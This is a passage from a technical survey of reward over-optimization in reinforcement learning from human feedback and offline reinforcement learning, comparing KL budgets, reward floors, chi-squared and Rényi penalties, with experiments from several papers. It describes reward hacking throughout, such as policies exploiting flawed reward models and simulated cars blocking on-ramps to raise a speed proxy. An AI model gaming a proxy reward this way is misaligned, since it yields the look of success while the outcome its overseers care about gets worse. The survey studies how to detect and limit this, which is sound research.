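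True reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, so a divergence budget tuned on a small policy might serve for a larger one. But reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a budget doesn't carry over from one method to the other. The relation between proxy score and true reward was more similar across the two methods, which favours a floor on the proxy score over a divergence budget when a team changes its training algorithm.

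In these runs, the KL penalty acted like early stopping. It raised the proxy score that the policy reached at a given divergence, as the theory of the frontier predicts, but didn't measurably improve the true reward at that divergence. If that holds generally, a more efficient optimizer would reach a required minimum proxy score at a smaller divergence and, if the true reward hasn't yet peaked, with less true reward.

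The formula also predicts that retraining the reward model along the way adds βd · log k of true reward when k rounds share the same total distance d, so the second round adds 0.69βd and the fourth only 0.29βd. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated retraining with a 410-million-parameter policy, small proxies and a 7-billion-parameter judge. In each of four rounds, they collected new comparisons on the latest policy's replies and trained a new reward model. Over-optimization shrank from round to round, most of all when they kept the comparisons from every earlier round, but the gains tailed off after three rounds for most methods. Some over-optimization remained after the fourth round in every variant.

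How large a budget should be depends on the data behind the reward model. Aouad and colleagues modelled true rewards as normally distributed with standard deviation σ and proved that

gain in true reward ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL budget, M the number of comparisons, and p the fraction of the compared responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The part with K comes from the same inequality as Pinsker's. The other part holds because M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, and the best of N normal draws is only about σ√(2 log N) above the average. A thousand relevant comparisons could support a gain of at most 3.9 standard deviations, and a million at most 5.4. Past that point, extra divergence can't add true reward, and a floor that demands more is demanding error.

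The experiments tested the dependence on data with a 70-billion-parameter judge, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest true reward along each curve grew in proportion to √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, and the fits explained about 95% to 99% of the variation. For the smallest proxy, a plain log M fitted about as well. Doubling the number of comparisons justifies only about 0.69 nats more budget. Nobody knows p for a real chatbot, so the formula is more useful for rescaling a budget that already works than for choosing the first one. The experiments also selected or reweighted existing samples instead of training a policy, so they don't cover problems that arise during training.

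### Rare outputs with extreme scores

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, model the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and ask how often the error is very large. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above t falls more slowly than any exponential in t. Stock market returns are an example, whereas a normal distribution is light-tailed.

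They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policy has an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and a divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Such a policy raises the total probability of all outputs that score above t to c/t. Those outputs contribute at least c to the average, however large t is. The divergence is at most about (c/t) · log(1/P(t)), where P(t) is the total probability of those outputs under the reference. With a heavy tail, log(1/P(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t grows.

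Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ under the reference, for every t above 1. With c = 1, each row of this table raises the average proxy reward by about 1.5:

| Outputs made more common | Their new probability | KL in nats | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error above 100 | 1% | 0.082 | 100 |
| Error above 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.013 | 1,000 |
| Error above 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.0017 | 10,000 |

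Under a KL budget, the proxy reward then has no maximum, because even a budget of 0.002 nats lets its average rise without limit. If the constraint is instead a reward floor 1.5 above the reference's average, a policy can meet it at 0.082 nats, 0.0017 nats, or less. Policies that meet the floor can therefore get ever closer to the reference, and none is the closest. In the last row, 99.99% of the outputs come from the reference's usual range, and the average proxy reward meets the floor even though the true reward is no higher than the reference's.

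For a true reward between 0 and 1, this failure wastes the training but does little damage, since replacing one output in 10,000 can lower the average true reward by at most 0.0001. A budget leaves room for more harm because the policy can still diverge further from the reference. Kwa and colleagues nevertheless expect the true reward to end up near the reference's level under a budget too. They consider a policy that can adjust the quality of its ordinary outputs, how often it exploits the reward, and how extreme the exploits are. Once the exploits are extreme, lowering quality reduces the proxy reward less than exploiting less often would, so the policy lowers quality to stay within its budget.

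One case is close to a floor. If a designer passes the average reward through a function that levels off and then applies a KL penalty, further reward soon adds almost nothing to the objective, so the divergence of near-optimal policies shrinks towards zero, and so does their true improvement.

A policy that keeps only outputs with a proxy reward above some threshold has the same weakness. If the proxy's error is heavy-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has a sufficiently lighter tail, then raising the threshold eventually brings the average true reward back to the reference policy's, because the most extreme proxy scores come almost entirely from error.

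By contrast, if the error and the true reward are both light-tailed and independent, and the true reward has no upper limit, then lowering the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. This can fail without independence, even if the error averages zero at every level of true reward. In one counterexample, the score is exact for unusually good and unusually bad outputs but noisy for ordinary ones, so strong selection picks ordinary outputs whose errors happen to raise their scores.

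Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models to see which case applies in practice. The scores for 16,000 texts written by a chat model were approximately normally distributed. They also searched for texts that would fool the larger reward model and found some with higher scores, but these were so improbable that producing one just 1% of the time would take more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. Heavy tails therefore probably don't explain over-optimization in chatbots. Kwa and colleagues attribute it instead to dependence, meaning that outputs with undeserved high scores tend to have features that people dislike. Gao and colleagues had reached a similar view from their curves, which showed the true reward falling. If the noise had been independent and normally distributed, the true reward would have risen more slowly than the proxy but never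 fallen.

Bounding the proxy removes the heavy-tail problem from both forms. If every output scores between 0 and 1, raising the average by 0.1 means moving at least 10% of the probability to different outputs, which takes at least 0.02 nats, so a few extreme outputs can no longer meet the floor. But a bound can make the reward worse. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading system, whose true reward is heavy-tailed. If its designer clips profits and losses, the reward may penalize a ruinous loss no more than a large one.

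The other remedy is to measure fidelity with a different divergence. In the table, the KL divergence falls from row to row while the chi-squared divergence rises from 100 to 10,000. Any policy that raises this proxy's average by 1.5 has a chi-squared divergence of at least 3, so it can't meet a floor at that level with almost no divergence. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result for Rényi divergences, which average a power of the ratio π/π_ref. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is log(1 + χ²). For a broad family of heavy tails, a limit on a Rényi divergence of order above 1 also limits how far the proxy can rise. Best-of-n has a similar limit.

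The experiments used deliberately heavy-tailed rewards, since common reward models appear light-tailed on ordinary prompts, and also included attacks on reward models with adversarial text. In both settings, the proxy and the true reward agreed better with higher-order Rényi penalties than with KL. These penalties still only limit how misleading the proxy can become, and don't guarantee that the true reward goes up.

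### The chi-squared bound

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a guarantee about the true reward, assuming only that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation ρ above zero on the reference's behaviour. People usually pick a proxy because it has such a correlation. In a traffic simulation, for example, higher average speed correlates with shorter journeys as long as the cars drive roughly as people do. But when automated cars were trained to maximize average speed, they learned to block the on-ramps, so that highway traffic flowed freely while other drivers waited indefinitely.

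To derive the bound, rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference, and call them z for the proxy and y for the true reward. Then

z = ρy + √(1 − ρ²) · e

where e is the part of the proxy that is uncorrelated with the true reward, also with variance 1. When the policy changes, the average of e can rise by at most √χ², where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the policy from the reference. The rest of the proxy's gain must come from y, so

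gain in y ≥ (1/ρ) · (gain in z − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²))

A designer can estimate every term on the right-hand side without access to the true reward, except ρ. Estimating ρ requires trustworthy judgements of a sample of the reference's behaviour. If the right-hand side is positive, the true reward has increased.

The bound doesn't favour either form. At a given proxy reward, it is strongest for the policy with the smallest chi-squared divergence, which the imitation-objective form selects. At a given divergence, it is strongest for the policy with the most proxy reward, which the reward-objective form selects. Neither constraint is enough by itself, because the bound requires both a large gain and a small divergence. With ρ = 0.5, the gain in z has to exceed 0.87 · √χ² but can never exceed √χ², so a mediocre proxy leaves only a narrow range of sufficient gains.

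The choice of divergence matters. In the three-reply example with a floor of 0.9, minimizing KL gives 80% good replies and 3.5% exploits, while minimizing chi-squared gives 89% good replies and 0.5% exploits. The bound guarantees at least 78% good replies for the KL policy and at least 82% for the chi-squared policy.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties in five environments with flawed proxy rewards. The penalties applied either to the action probabilities in each situation, as in chatbot training, or to the visit frequencies, which also reflect where the actions lead. The two are equivalent for chatbots that reply once. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better.

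| Environment | Reference | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on visits | Chi-squared on visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic rules | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

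Every penalty prevented the collapse that occurred without one. In insulin dosing, nearly all of the improvement came from using visit frequencies, because slightly smaller doses at every step add up to dangerous glucose levels. Chi-squared made a large difference only in the tomato-watering grid, and its advantage of 0.13 in the chatbot is smaller than the spread between runs with KL. In the pandemic simulation, a KL penalty on visited states alone did better still, at −10.24. These results use the best penalty strength in each case, which a designer who can't observe the true reward would have to guess. Guessing is safer with chi-squared penalties, which tended to work over a wider range of strengths.

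There is a statistical reason to prefer chi-squared when the reward comes from limited data. A reward model learns from the reference's outputs, so its accuracy is known only there. If its root-mean-square error on those outputs is ε, then its average error on a new policy's outputs is at most

ε · √C, where C = E_π[π/π_ref] = 1 + χ²

Suppose a test gives the wrong verdict on 1% of the reference's outputs, so ε = 0.1. If the reference passes 10% of the time and the floor is 90%, C is 8.1 and the average error is at most 0.28. The true pass rate is then at least 62%. At the exact solution it is at least 81%, because wrongly passed outputs become at most 9 times as common as under the reference. If a policy collapsed onto the wrongly passed outputs, C would be 100 and the bound would guarantee nothing.

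*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) shows that a KL penalty is too weak to stop a model from overfitting an inaccurate reward. Its method, χPO, changes one line of DPO to add a chi-squared penalty. DPO uses β · log(π/π_ref) as a reply's reward, while χPO uses β · (π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref)). Suppose β = 0.1 and a reply has a reward 1 higher than that of a reply whose probability hasn't changed. DPO would make the higher-reward reply about 22,000 times as likely as it was under the reference model, and χPO would make it about 9 times as likely.

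The number of comparisons that χPO needs to compete with a given policy depends on that policy's C. For standard methods, it depends on the largest C of any policy the model could learn, which can be extremely large for a language model. So χPO, which is Huang and colleagues' method, can't end up much worse than the reference if it has enough data and people's choices follow the usual model of preferences. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can have such a guarantee without that assumption about preferences. χPO keeps reward as the objective, but its guarantee comes from the divergence it uses.

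### Correcting the reward instead

All of these methods restrict the policy without correcting the faulty reward. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object that staying near a reference also rules out valuable improvements and hides the deeper question of what the objective should be. In the three-reply example, a policy that always gives good replies is 0.70 nats from the reference. This is within the budget of 1.76 nats, but the score ranks that policy below one that exploits the reward in 30% of its replies, and changing the budget doesn't change the ranking.

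Their alternative considers every reward function within some distance of the learned one, measures how far the policy falls short of the best policy for each, and minimizes the largest shortfall. In training, this becomes a small bonus added to the reward. In a test without a KL penalty in the objective, the method's true reward peaked at 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO, the standard algorithm for chatbots. A more familiar robust method, which maximizes the worst-case reward itself, reached only 0.79 because it was too cautious.

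Wang and colleagues still use the KL divergence from the reference to decide how much to doubt the reward as training proceeds. As the doubt grows, their exact solution approaches a policy that gives every possible reply the same probability. A language model with that policy would produce gibberish, whereas a designer who completely distrusts the reward in a KL-based method gets the reference back.

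Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use new human judgements to correct a flawed reward. They train a policy on the reward, ask people to compare its behaviour with the reference policy's, fit a correction that they add to the original reward, and repeat. Where people already agree with the original reward, the method discourages any correction. Where they disagree with it, the method favours lowering the score of the worse behaviour over raising that of the better one, since most known exploits involve undeserved reward. On benchmarks that include the traffic and insulin problems, this took far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch.

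Here the reference serves only as a contrast that helps to expose the exploit, so it doesn't have to be good. This is an advantage over every guarantee above, because staying close to a bad reference guarantees bad performance, and a designer has to accept a large divergence to get anything better.

But repair fixes only the errors that people have seen, and Wolf and colleagues still found over-optimization after four rounds of it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. In the paper's model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy does worse than one that ignores it, unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. But even a modest amount can make a proxy useful if the agent's capability is limited, for example by a KL term that keeps it near a default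 distribution.

Because the error bound is ε · √C, halving the reward model's error ε allows C to be four times as large for the same guarantee. With the 10% reference and wrong verdicts on 1% of its outputs, the guaranteed true pass rate at a 90% floor was 62%. Cutting the wrong verdicts to 0.25% raises it to 76% without moving the policy closer to the reference.

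## Experiments on language and image generators

These guarantees don't show which form trains better in practice. Moskovitz and colleagues compared both forms in a dialogue experiment with GPT-2. The model read five consecutive utterances from a conversation and wrote the next one. DailyDialog, a collection of conversation transcripts, supplied 35,000 training examples.

The wording reward was METEOR, which also accounts for synonyms and phrasing. The intent reward was 1 if a classifier assigned the model's reply and the human reply the same intent, and 0 otherwise.

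### Proxy points

Moskovitz and colleagues use the term "proxy point" for the value of a proxy reward at which over-optimization begins. To find these points, they trained GPT-2 on one reward at a time, with no KL penalty and five random seeds, and recorded an evaluation score during training. For both rewards, the evaluation score rose and then fell. It also peaked when plotted against KL divergence.

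The evaluation score stood in for the true reward. Half of it used three standard scores (BLEU, SacreBLEU and ROUGE-2) to measure overlap with the wording of the human reply. The other half combined two counts of distinct three-word sequences with the maximum length of a reply.

The two rewards are correlated, so the best stopping point for one depends on the value of the other. The researchers fitted a surface that predicts the evaluation score from both rewards and found its highest point, at a METEOR score of 0.23 and an intent score of 0.48. Training towards this pair worked better than training towards the two peaks they had measured separately.

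### Six objectives

| Name | Objective | Constraints |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without KL | Maximize a weighted sum of the two rewards | None |
| PPO | Maximize the weighted sum | KL budget |
| PPO-SAT | Minimize the squared gap between each reward and its proxy point | None |
| All-PPO | Maximize the weighted sum | Each reward at most its proxy point, and a KL budget |
| μ-PPO | Minimize KL | Each reward at least its proxy point |
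| ξ-PPO | Minimize KL | Each reward exactly at its proxy point |

The last two use imitation as the objective and learn the reward weights during training. PPO and PPO-SAT need fixed weights, which the researchers chose from ten tuning runs for each method. They had used the same number of runs to find the proxy points.

After 128,000 training steps, ξ-PPO had the highest evaluation score, slightly ahead of μ-PPO, and both beat the other methods. The margin was modest. The final scores of ξ-PPO and PPO differ by at most about 0.08, since a plot that includes both covers only the range from 0.64 to 0.72.

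Moskovitz and colleagues also trained PPO and ξ-PPO for three times as long, with three seeds each. PPO's weights had been tuned for the original length, and ξ-PPO's score held up better than PPO's. But one ξ-PPO run became unstable at about twice the original length. Its METEOR score fell below the target, and its evaluation score also fell.

The thresholds had to be fairly accurate. When both were 10% too low, the evaluation score rose faster at first but levelled off at a lower value. The early rise was faster because the policy reached the targets sooner and could then move back towards GPT-2. Thresholds 10% too high also lowered the score. The raised intent target may have been out of reach, since it was about 0.53 and the fitted surface covers intent scores only up to about 0.52.

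Finding the proxy points took many runs, so the researchers also tried searching for them within a single run. Their method keeps three candidate pairs of thresholds. It trains the policy until it reaches each pair, measures the evaluation score there, and replaces the worst pair with one on the far side of the other two. One run took 256,000 steps and performed well, whereas PPO and ξ-PPO each needed about 1.4 million steps including their preliminary runs. With BLEU added as a third reward, the search beat PPO with a third of the training steps. But BLEU is also part of the main experiment's evaluation score, so this was a less demanding test of over-optimization.

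### The form or the stopping point

Part of ξ-PPO's advantage may come from information that PPO lacked. In theory, ξ-PPO's solution is the reference reweighted by

exp(λ₁ · METEOR + λ₂ · intent)

with multipliers that bring both averages to their targets. PPO with reward weights w₁ and w₂ and a KL penalty β has the same solution if w₁/β = λ₁ and w₂/β = λ₂. A wide enough search over PPO's settings would therefore include ξ-PPO's policy.

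The search over PPO settings was narrow. All ten runs used the same target KL divergence, 0.5, and varied only the weights on the two rewards. If the controller holds the divergence at its target, only the ratio of the weights affects the ideal policy. Four of the ten settings weighted the rewards equally, so the search covered only seven ratios. Moskovitz and colleagues give no reason for choosing 0.5. The baseline would have been fairer if they had tuned the target divergence against the evaluation score, as they did with the reward thresholds.

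PPO-SAT and All-PPO used the proxy points without making fidelity the objective, and both did worse than ξ-PPO. However, neither isolates the effect of that choice. PPO-SAT penalizes each reply separately, and a reply's intent score is either 0 or 1. With a target of 0.48, a reply with the right intent receives a penalty of 0.52² ≈ 0.27, and one with the wrong intent receives 0.48² ≈ 0.23. The intent penalty is therefore lowest when the intent never matches, although the aim was a match 48% of the time. All-PPO kept both rewards below their caps, so it stopped short of the point that μ-PPO and ξ-PPO reached, and its multipliers were unstable.

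The researchers suggest that adjusting the weights during training helps in itself, because training with the best multipliers held fixed may not converge to the constrained solution. This convergence problem is less of a concern here than for the simulated walker, whose objective had no KL term.

The evaluation score also favours the imitation-objective form. Half of it measures variety and length, and a model that stays close to GPT-2 is likely to keep more of GPT-2's variety. The researchers chose the components so that over-optimizing either reward would lower the score, not to model human preferences. They used the same score to set the thresholds and to judge the results.

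The sample replies show that a higher score does not always mean a better reply. In one conversation, a doctor is about to examine a patient with a sore throat and a headache. The μ-PPO model continued with "What's wrong with your food?", which scored 0.67, while a more sensible reply from PPO scored 0.64. The experiment is good evidence that it helps to stop increasing each reward at a measured point, but only weak evidence that fidelity should be the objective.

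### A second test with learned reward models

In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested ξ-PPO on a larger model with a learned reward. They trained a reward model with 8 billion parameters on 57,000 human-style comparisons and treated its scores as the true reward. They then used it to relabel 30,000 comparisons, and trained proxy reward models with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters on the result. The policy was Alpaca-7B, a chat model with 7 billion parameters.

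They looked for the proxy point in the same way, by training without a KL penalty until the true reward began to fall. They repeated this several times and used the most cautious value as the target. ξ-PPO kept the proxy reward near the target, but the true reward kept changing. Reply length also varied more unpredictably than with any other method they tested. They concluded that a threshold on the proxy reward may not be enough to show when over-optimization begins.

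In theory, an exact target for average proxy reward has one solution, the policy closest to the reference that meets the target. But many other policies have the same average, some with a much lower true reward, and a policy in training can move among them before it converges. Gao and colleagues had found a fairly consistent relation between proxy and true reward across two optimization methods, which would make a proxy threshold transferable between them. The result here is a reason not to rely on that relation while the multiplier is still changing.

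The way Dai and colleagues implemented the multiplier may have contributed to the instability. The proxy reward has weight μ and fidelity has weight 1 − μ, so the equivalent KL penalty is β = (1 − μ)/μ. A penalty of 0.05 corresponds to μ ≈ 0.95. Raising μ to 0.98 cuts the penalty to 0.02, and at μ = 1 fidelity has no weight. A small error in μ therefore has a large effect. They also replaced the smooth limit on μ with a hard one, because their large batches left few training steps to adjust μ.

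Their own method keeps reward as the objective and uses the reward model's training data as the reference. A second output of the reward model predicts how likely each next token (a word or part of a word) would be in that data. If the policy chooses a token with a predicted probability below 0.0001, training gives the choice a very low value. Training does not favor common tokens over rare ones among the rest. The method reached the highest true reward with each of the three proxies, and it avoided over-optimization at larger KL divergences than a KL penalty did.

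This constraint is used because the proxy is less accurate on unfamiliar text. In one run, the proxy agreed with the true reward on 75.9% of comparisons involving replies with only supported tokens, and on 58.1% of those involving other replies. The gap was about 9 and 16 percentage points in two further runs. Some of the difference may be due to length, since a longer reply is more likely to contain at least one unsupported token.

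In a separate test with GPT-4o as the judge, the new method's replies beat those of the starting model 61.5% of the time after 158 training steps. PPO without a KL penalty won 50.8% of the time after 79 steps but 46.8% after 158. These results support limiting the policy to familiar text, but they don't compare the two forms because the test did not include ξ-PPO.

### Image models

A diffusion model makes an image by starting with random noise and removing a little of it at each of many steps. Developers who train one on a reward, such as an aesthetic score, usually choose the reward-objective form. *Diffusion Alignment Beyond KL* (2026) presents a common version, which sums over all the steps the reward minus β times the KL divergence from the pretrained model. The penalty's stated purpose is to stabilize training, prevent collapse onto a few outputs and preserve what the pretrained model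 has learned.

In *Reward-Directed Score-Based Diffusion Models via q-Learning* (2024), a method that maximized only reward, without the penalty, reached the highest average reward but moved far from the true data distribution. The choice of reference also mattered. When the pretrained model was poor, DPOK, which penalizes divergence from that model, ended even further from the data than the pretrained model was. The paper's own method, which aims to stay close to the data instead, ended closer to it than the pretrained model was.

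Khalafi, Ding and Ribeiro (2024), in *Constrained Diffusion Models via Dual Training*, made fidelity the objective:

minimize KL(q‖p) subject to KL(qᵢ‖p) ≤ bᵢ for each i

Here p is the model, q is the distribution of the original data, and each qᵢ is another distribution that the model should cover, such as images of an underrepresented group. All of the divergences are forward KL. The problem is convex, so strong duality holds, and the solution is a mixture:

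p = (q + Σ λᵢ qᵢ) / (1 + Σ λᵢ)

One of their examples is a set of celebrity photographs in which 42% of the faces are labeled "male". If q₁ is the distribution of the male faces, a model that copies the dataset exactly has KL(q₁‖p) = ln(1/0.42) ≈ 0.87 nats. A limit of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats requires half of the model's faces to be male. The multiplier is then 0.16, which means adding 16 male faces to every 100 images from the dataset. The proportions within each group don't change. Khalifa and colleagues' method for language models has the same solution for a constraint on group shares, although its objective uses the opposite direction of KL.

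Khalafi and colleagues find the multipliers by dual ascent, refitting the network to the mixture as the multipliers change. Their constrained models produced more images from the minority classes. In another task, they adapted a pretrained model to new data while limiting the loss of its original abilities. An unconstrained model tended to overfit the new data.

A 2025 follow-up extended the approach to floors on rewards, with divergence from a pretrained model as the objective. When fidelity means KL(p‖q), the ideal solution is a tilted distribution, as in language models, and the network has to learn it while the multipliers are still changing. Hadou, Uslu and Ribeiro (2026) note in *Constrained Diffusion Models with Primal-Dual Inference* that, with both earlier methods, training the network to convergence after every change in the multipliers takes a lot of compute, but stopping early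 leaves a network that blends several past targets. The finished model also can't adapt if the designer later changes the constraint.

Hadou and colleagues instead train one network that takes the multiplier as an input. At each denoising step, the sampler estimates what the finished samples will look like, checks whether their average meets the constraint, and adjusts the multiplier for the next step. The method matched an improved version of the older approach with less than a tenth as many outer training iterations, and it adapted better when the constraints changed. The experiments covered a simulated distribution, wireless power allocation and investment portfolios, but not images. Their reference is a uniform distribution, so they don't test whether the method preserves what a pretrained model has learned.

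Fidelity can also be the objective when the aim is to remove something. *Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (2026) minimizes the divergence from the pretrained model while requiring a minimum divergence from the distribution of each unwanted concept:

minimize KL(p‖q) subject to KL(p‖qᵢ) ≥ bᵢ for each i

Unlike a floor on average reward, a minimum divergence is not a convex constraint, because two models can each be far from the concept while their mixture is close to it. The usual argument for strong duality therefore doesn't apply, so the paper's training method, dual ascent, may not find the best model.

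### The KL term in training on verifiable rewards

Many reasoning models learn from verifiable rewards, which a program assigns by checking an answer or running a test. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert says current practice is to use a small fixed KL penalty or, in many recipes for training with these rewards, none. TRL, a widely used training library, has removed its adaptive controller, which kept the KL divergence near a chosen budget.

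Lambert gives several examples from language model training:

| Recipe or run | KL penalty | Stated reason or result |
|---|---|---|
| open-instruct, a training codebase | β = 0.05, fixed | None given |
| OLMo-2-7B, trained directly from the base model | None | Reward rose over about a million episodes; KL rose, then wandered |
| GLM-5 | None | To speed up improvement |
| Kimi K2 to K3 | None, and no reference policy | None given |
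| TMax, an agent that works in a computer terminal | None | A small penalty made collapse less severe but lowered reward |

TMax, from Lambert's own team, is the only one of these with a reported comparison. According to the formula for the optimum, a small β barely lowers pass/fail reward there, as with the GRPO penalties discussed earlier. If TMax's reward is pass/fail, the penalty probably lowered it by slowing training rather than through a simple trade-off between reward and fidelity. This would fit the reason given for GLM-5, and also Song and Zhu's finding that briefly trained models behave as if the penalty were several times its nominal size.

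Lambert also considers verifiable rewards much less prone to over-optimization than learned reward models. This removes the need for a safeguard against a flawed reward, but a penalty can also preserve variety. With β = 0, as with a slack budget, the objective does not favour keeping the reference model's variety over repeating one answer per problem. In Kruszewski and colleagues' theorem-proving experiments, a penalty of 0.1 largely prevented the loss of coverage seen without it. A developer who needs only one correct answer per problem may accept that loss in exchange for faster training.

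Training agents that use tools over many turns has a different stability problem. One program runs the model to generate its actions and another computes the updates, and the two can give slightly different probabilities for the same token. An agent may also start a long task under one version of the model and finish it under a later one. In both cases, the updates rely on actions sampled from a policy that differs from the one being trained. In TMax, training was stable below 5 turns and became increasingly unstable beyond 10. Lambert reports that such training now fails because of drift from this sampling policy, not drift from the original model.

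PPO limits this drift by comparing each token's probability under the two policies, typically restricting the ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2. The ratio is a poor measure for rare tokens. If a token's probability rises from 0.1% to 0.3%, the ratio is 3, far outside the limit, although the policy has barely changed. If another token's probability rises from 50% to 59%, the ratio is 1.18, which is allowed, although the change in percentage points is 45 times as large. DPPO, a newer method, uses the absolute change instead and ignores tokens whose probability changes too much. GLM-5 and Kimi also exclude tokens when their probabilities under the two policies differ too much.

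These limits apply to each update, so they don't restrict the total distance from the original model. The sampling policy moves along with the model, much as the reference did when Song and Zhu replaced it after every round, so many small steps in the same direction can take the model far from where it started. Lambert points out that training on a model's own outputs tends to keep it fairly close to its starting point even without a penalty, but unlike a KL budget, this tendency doesn't set a limit.

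## Offline reinforcement learning: staying near a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, a policy learns from a fixed log of what an earlier policy did, such as records of driving or medical treatment, because trying out a half-trained policy would be expensive or dangerous. The policy being trained never acts during training, unlike the models in the experiments so far, which kept producing new outputs and receiving new scores. Each entry in the log contains a situation s, an action a, a reward r and the next situation s′. The reference policy is whatever rule chose the logged actions. Often nobody knows that rule, so developers have to estimate it from the log.

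### Why value estimates fail outside the log

Most offline methods learn a value function, Q(s, a). It estimates the total reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in situation s, with each later step discounted by a factor γ, often 0.99. Training repeatedly fits Q(s, a) to the target

r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

The maximum is taken over every possible action in s′, including actions that never appear there in the log. The network's estimates for these actions are guesses, and the maximum tends to select guesses that are too high. An agent that could act would try the overrated action, earn less than expected and correct the estimate. Offline, the error remains and spreads to the estimates for earlier situations. Suppose every action is really worth 0, and the estimates for ten actions have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest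 estimate then averages 1.54, and repeated updates with γ = 0.99 raise the estimated values to about 150.

*Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) showed this failure with HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. A standard algorithm trained on a log of expert behaviour produced enormous value estimates but negative actual returns, and a larger log didn't help. The same kind of algorithm often did well on logs of random actions, which leave few actions untried.

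The constraint in offline learning therefore protects the estimate of reward. Ziegler and colleagues had two reasons for their KL term, and this was one of them. In offline learning it is usually the only reason, since the designer may not care about the logged behaviour for its own sake. This affects which measure of fidelity makes sense, because protecting the estimates only requires the policy to avoid actions that are rare in the log. If the log is split evenly among ten actions, a policy that always takes the best one has a KL divergence of ln 10 ≈ 2.30 nats from the logged behaviour, even though the log contains plenty of evidence about that action.

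### BEAR and BRAC

BEAR, the method that Kumar and colleagues proposed, aims for a support constraint, which forbids actions whose probability under the reference is below some threshold. Dai and colleagues' limit on rare tokens has the same purpose. BEAR approximates this with a budget:

maximize E[min over j of Q_j(s, a)] subject to MMD(π, π_ref) ≤ 0.05

It trains several value functions Q_j and uses the lowest estimate to guard against overestimation. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares a sample of the policy's actions with a sample of the reference's. It is small when actions from different samples are about as similar as actions within one sample. With only four or five actions per sample, MMD hardly distinguishes between policies that use the same actions in different proportions, which suits a support constraint. Dual ascent adjusts the multiplier. When the researchers used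 KL instead of MMD, value estimates often diverged, although KL worked well on HalfCheetah.

Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that at the recommended threshold, BEAR's multiplier kept rising because the policy almost never satisfied the constraint. Some policy can always meet a limit on an exact divergence, but BEAR's estimate is above zero even for two samples from the same policy. With four actions in each sample and an average similarity of 0.8 between different actions, the estimated squared MMD averages 0.1. The threshold may therefore have been impossible to meet, in which case BEAR was in effect applying a large and growing penalty.

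The BRAC framework can reproduce BEAR and many variants of it. BRAC can penalize the policy's divergence from the behavior in the dataset in two places. Policy regularization subtracts α times the divergence only when the policy chooses actions. A value penalty also subtracts this amount from the reward at every later step, so an action's value accounts for the divergence it will lead to.

For each of four simulated bodies, they recorded five logs of a million steps each with a partly trained policy, most of them with added noise. The table averages the published scores over the five logs. The methods in the last three columns use MMD.

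| Body | Partly trained policy | Cloning | No constraint | BEAR, learned weight | Fixed weight, policy only | Fixed weight, value penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,241 | 1,251 | below 0 | 2,015 | 2,412 | 2,684 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,206 | 3,908 | 5,883 | 5,326 | 6,168 | 6,300 |
| Hopper | 1,202 | 559 | 453 | 1,476 | 1,902 | 2,036 |
| Walker2d | 1,439 | 1,205 | 140 | 2,536 | 2,857 | 3,090 |

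BEAR also differed from the fixed-weight versions in the size and number of its networks, so the table overstates the effect of the weight. In a comparison that changed only how the weight was set, a fixed weight had a modest but consistent advantage. No divergence, including KL, was consistently better than the others.

The strength of the penalty mattered more than its type. Wu and colleagues chose the strength by testing policies in the simulator, which a designer with only logged data can't do. They also found that estimated values poorly predicted which policy would perform best.

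Overestimated values are a particular problem for a reward floor. The designer can check the floor only against estimated values, so the policy closest to the reference that meets it may do so by choosing a few badly overestimated actions. Making imitation the objective then fails in the same way as it does with heavy-tailed rewards. Adding a penalty to the policy update doesn't remove the risk either, since *BRAC+* (2021) proves that value estimates can still diverge.

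### Advantage-weighted regression

Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, developed a method (AWR) that trains the policy only on recorded actions. It starts from a KL budget. The advantage A(s, a) is the return after taking action a in situation s, minus the average return from s. The problem is

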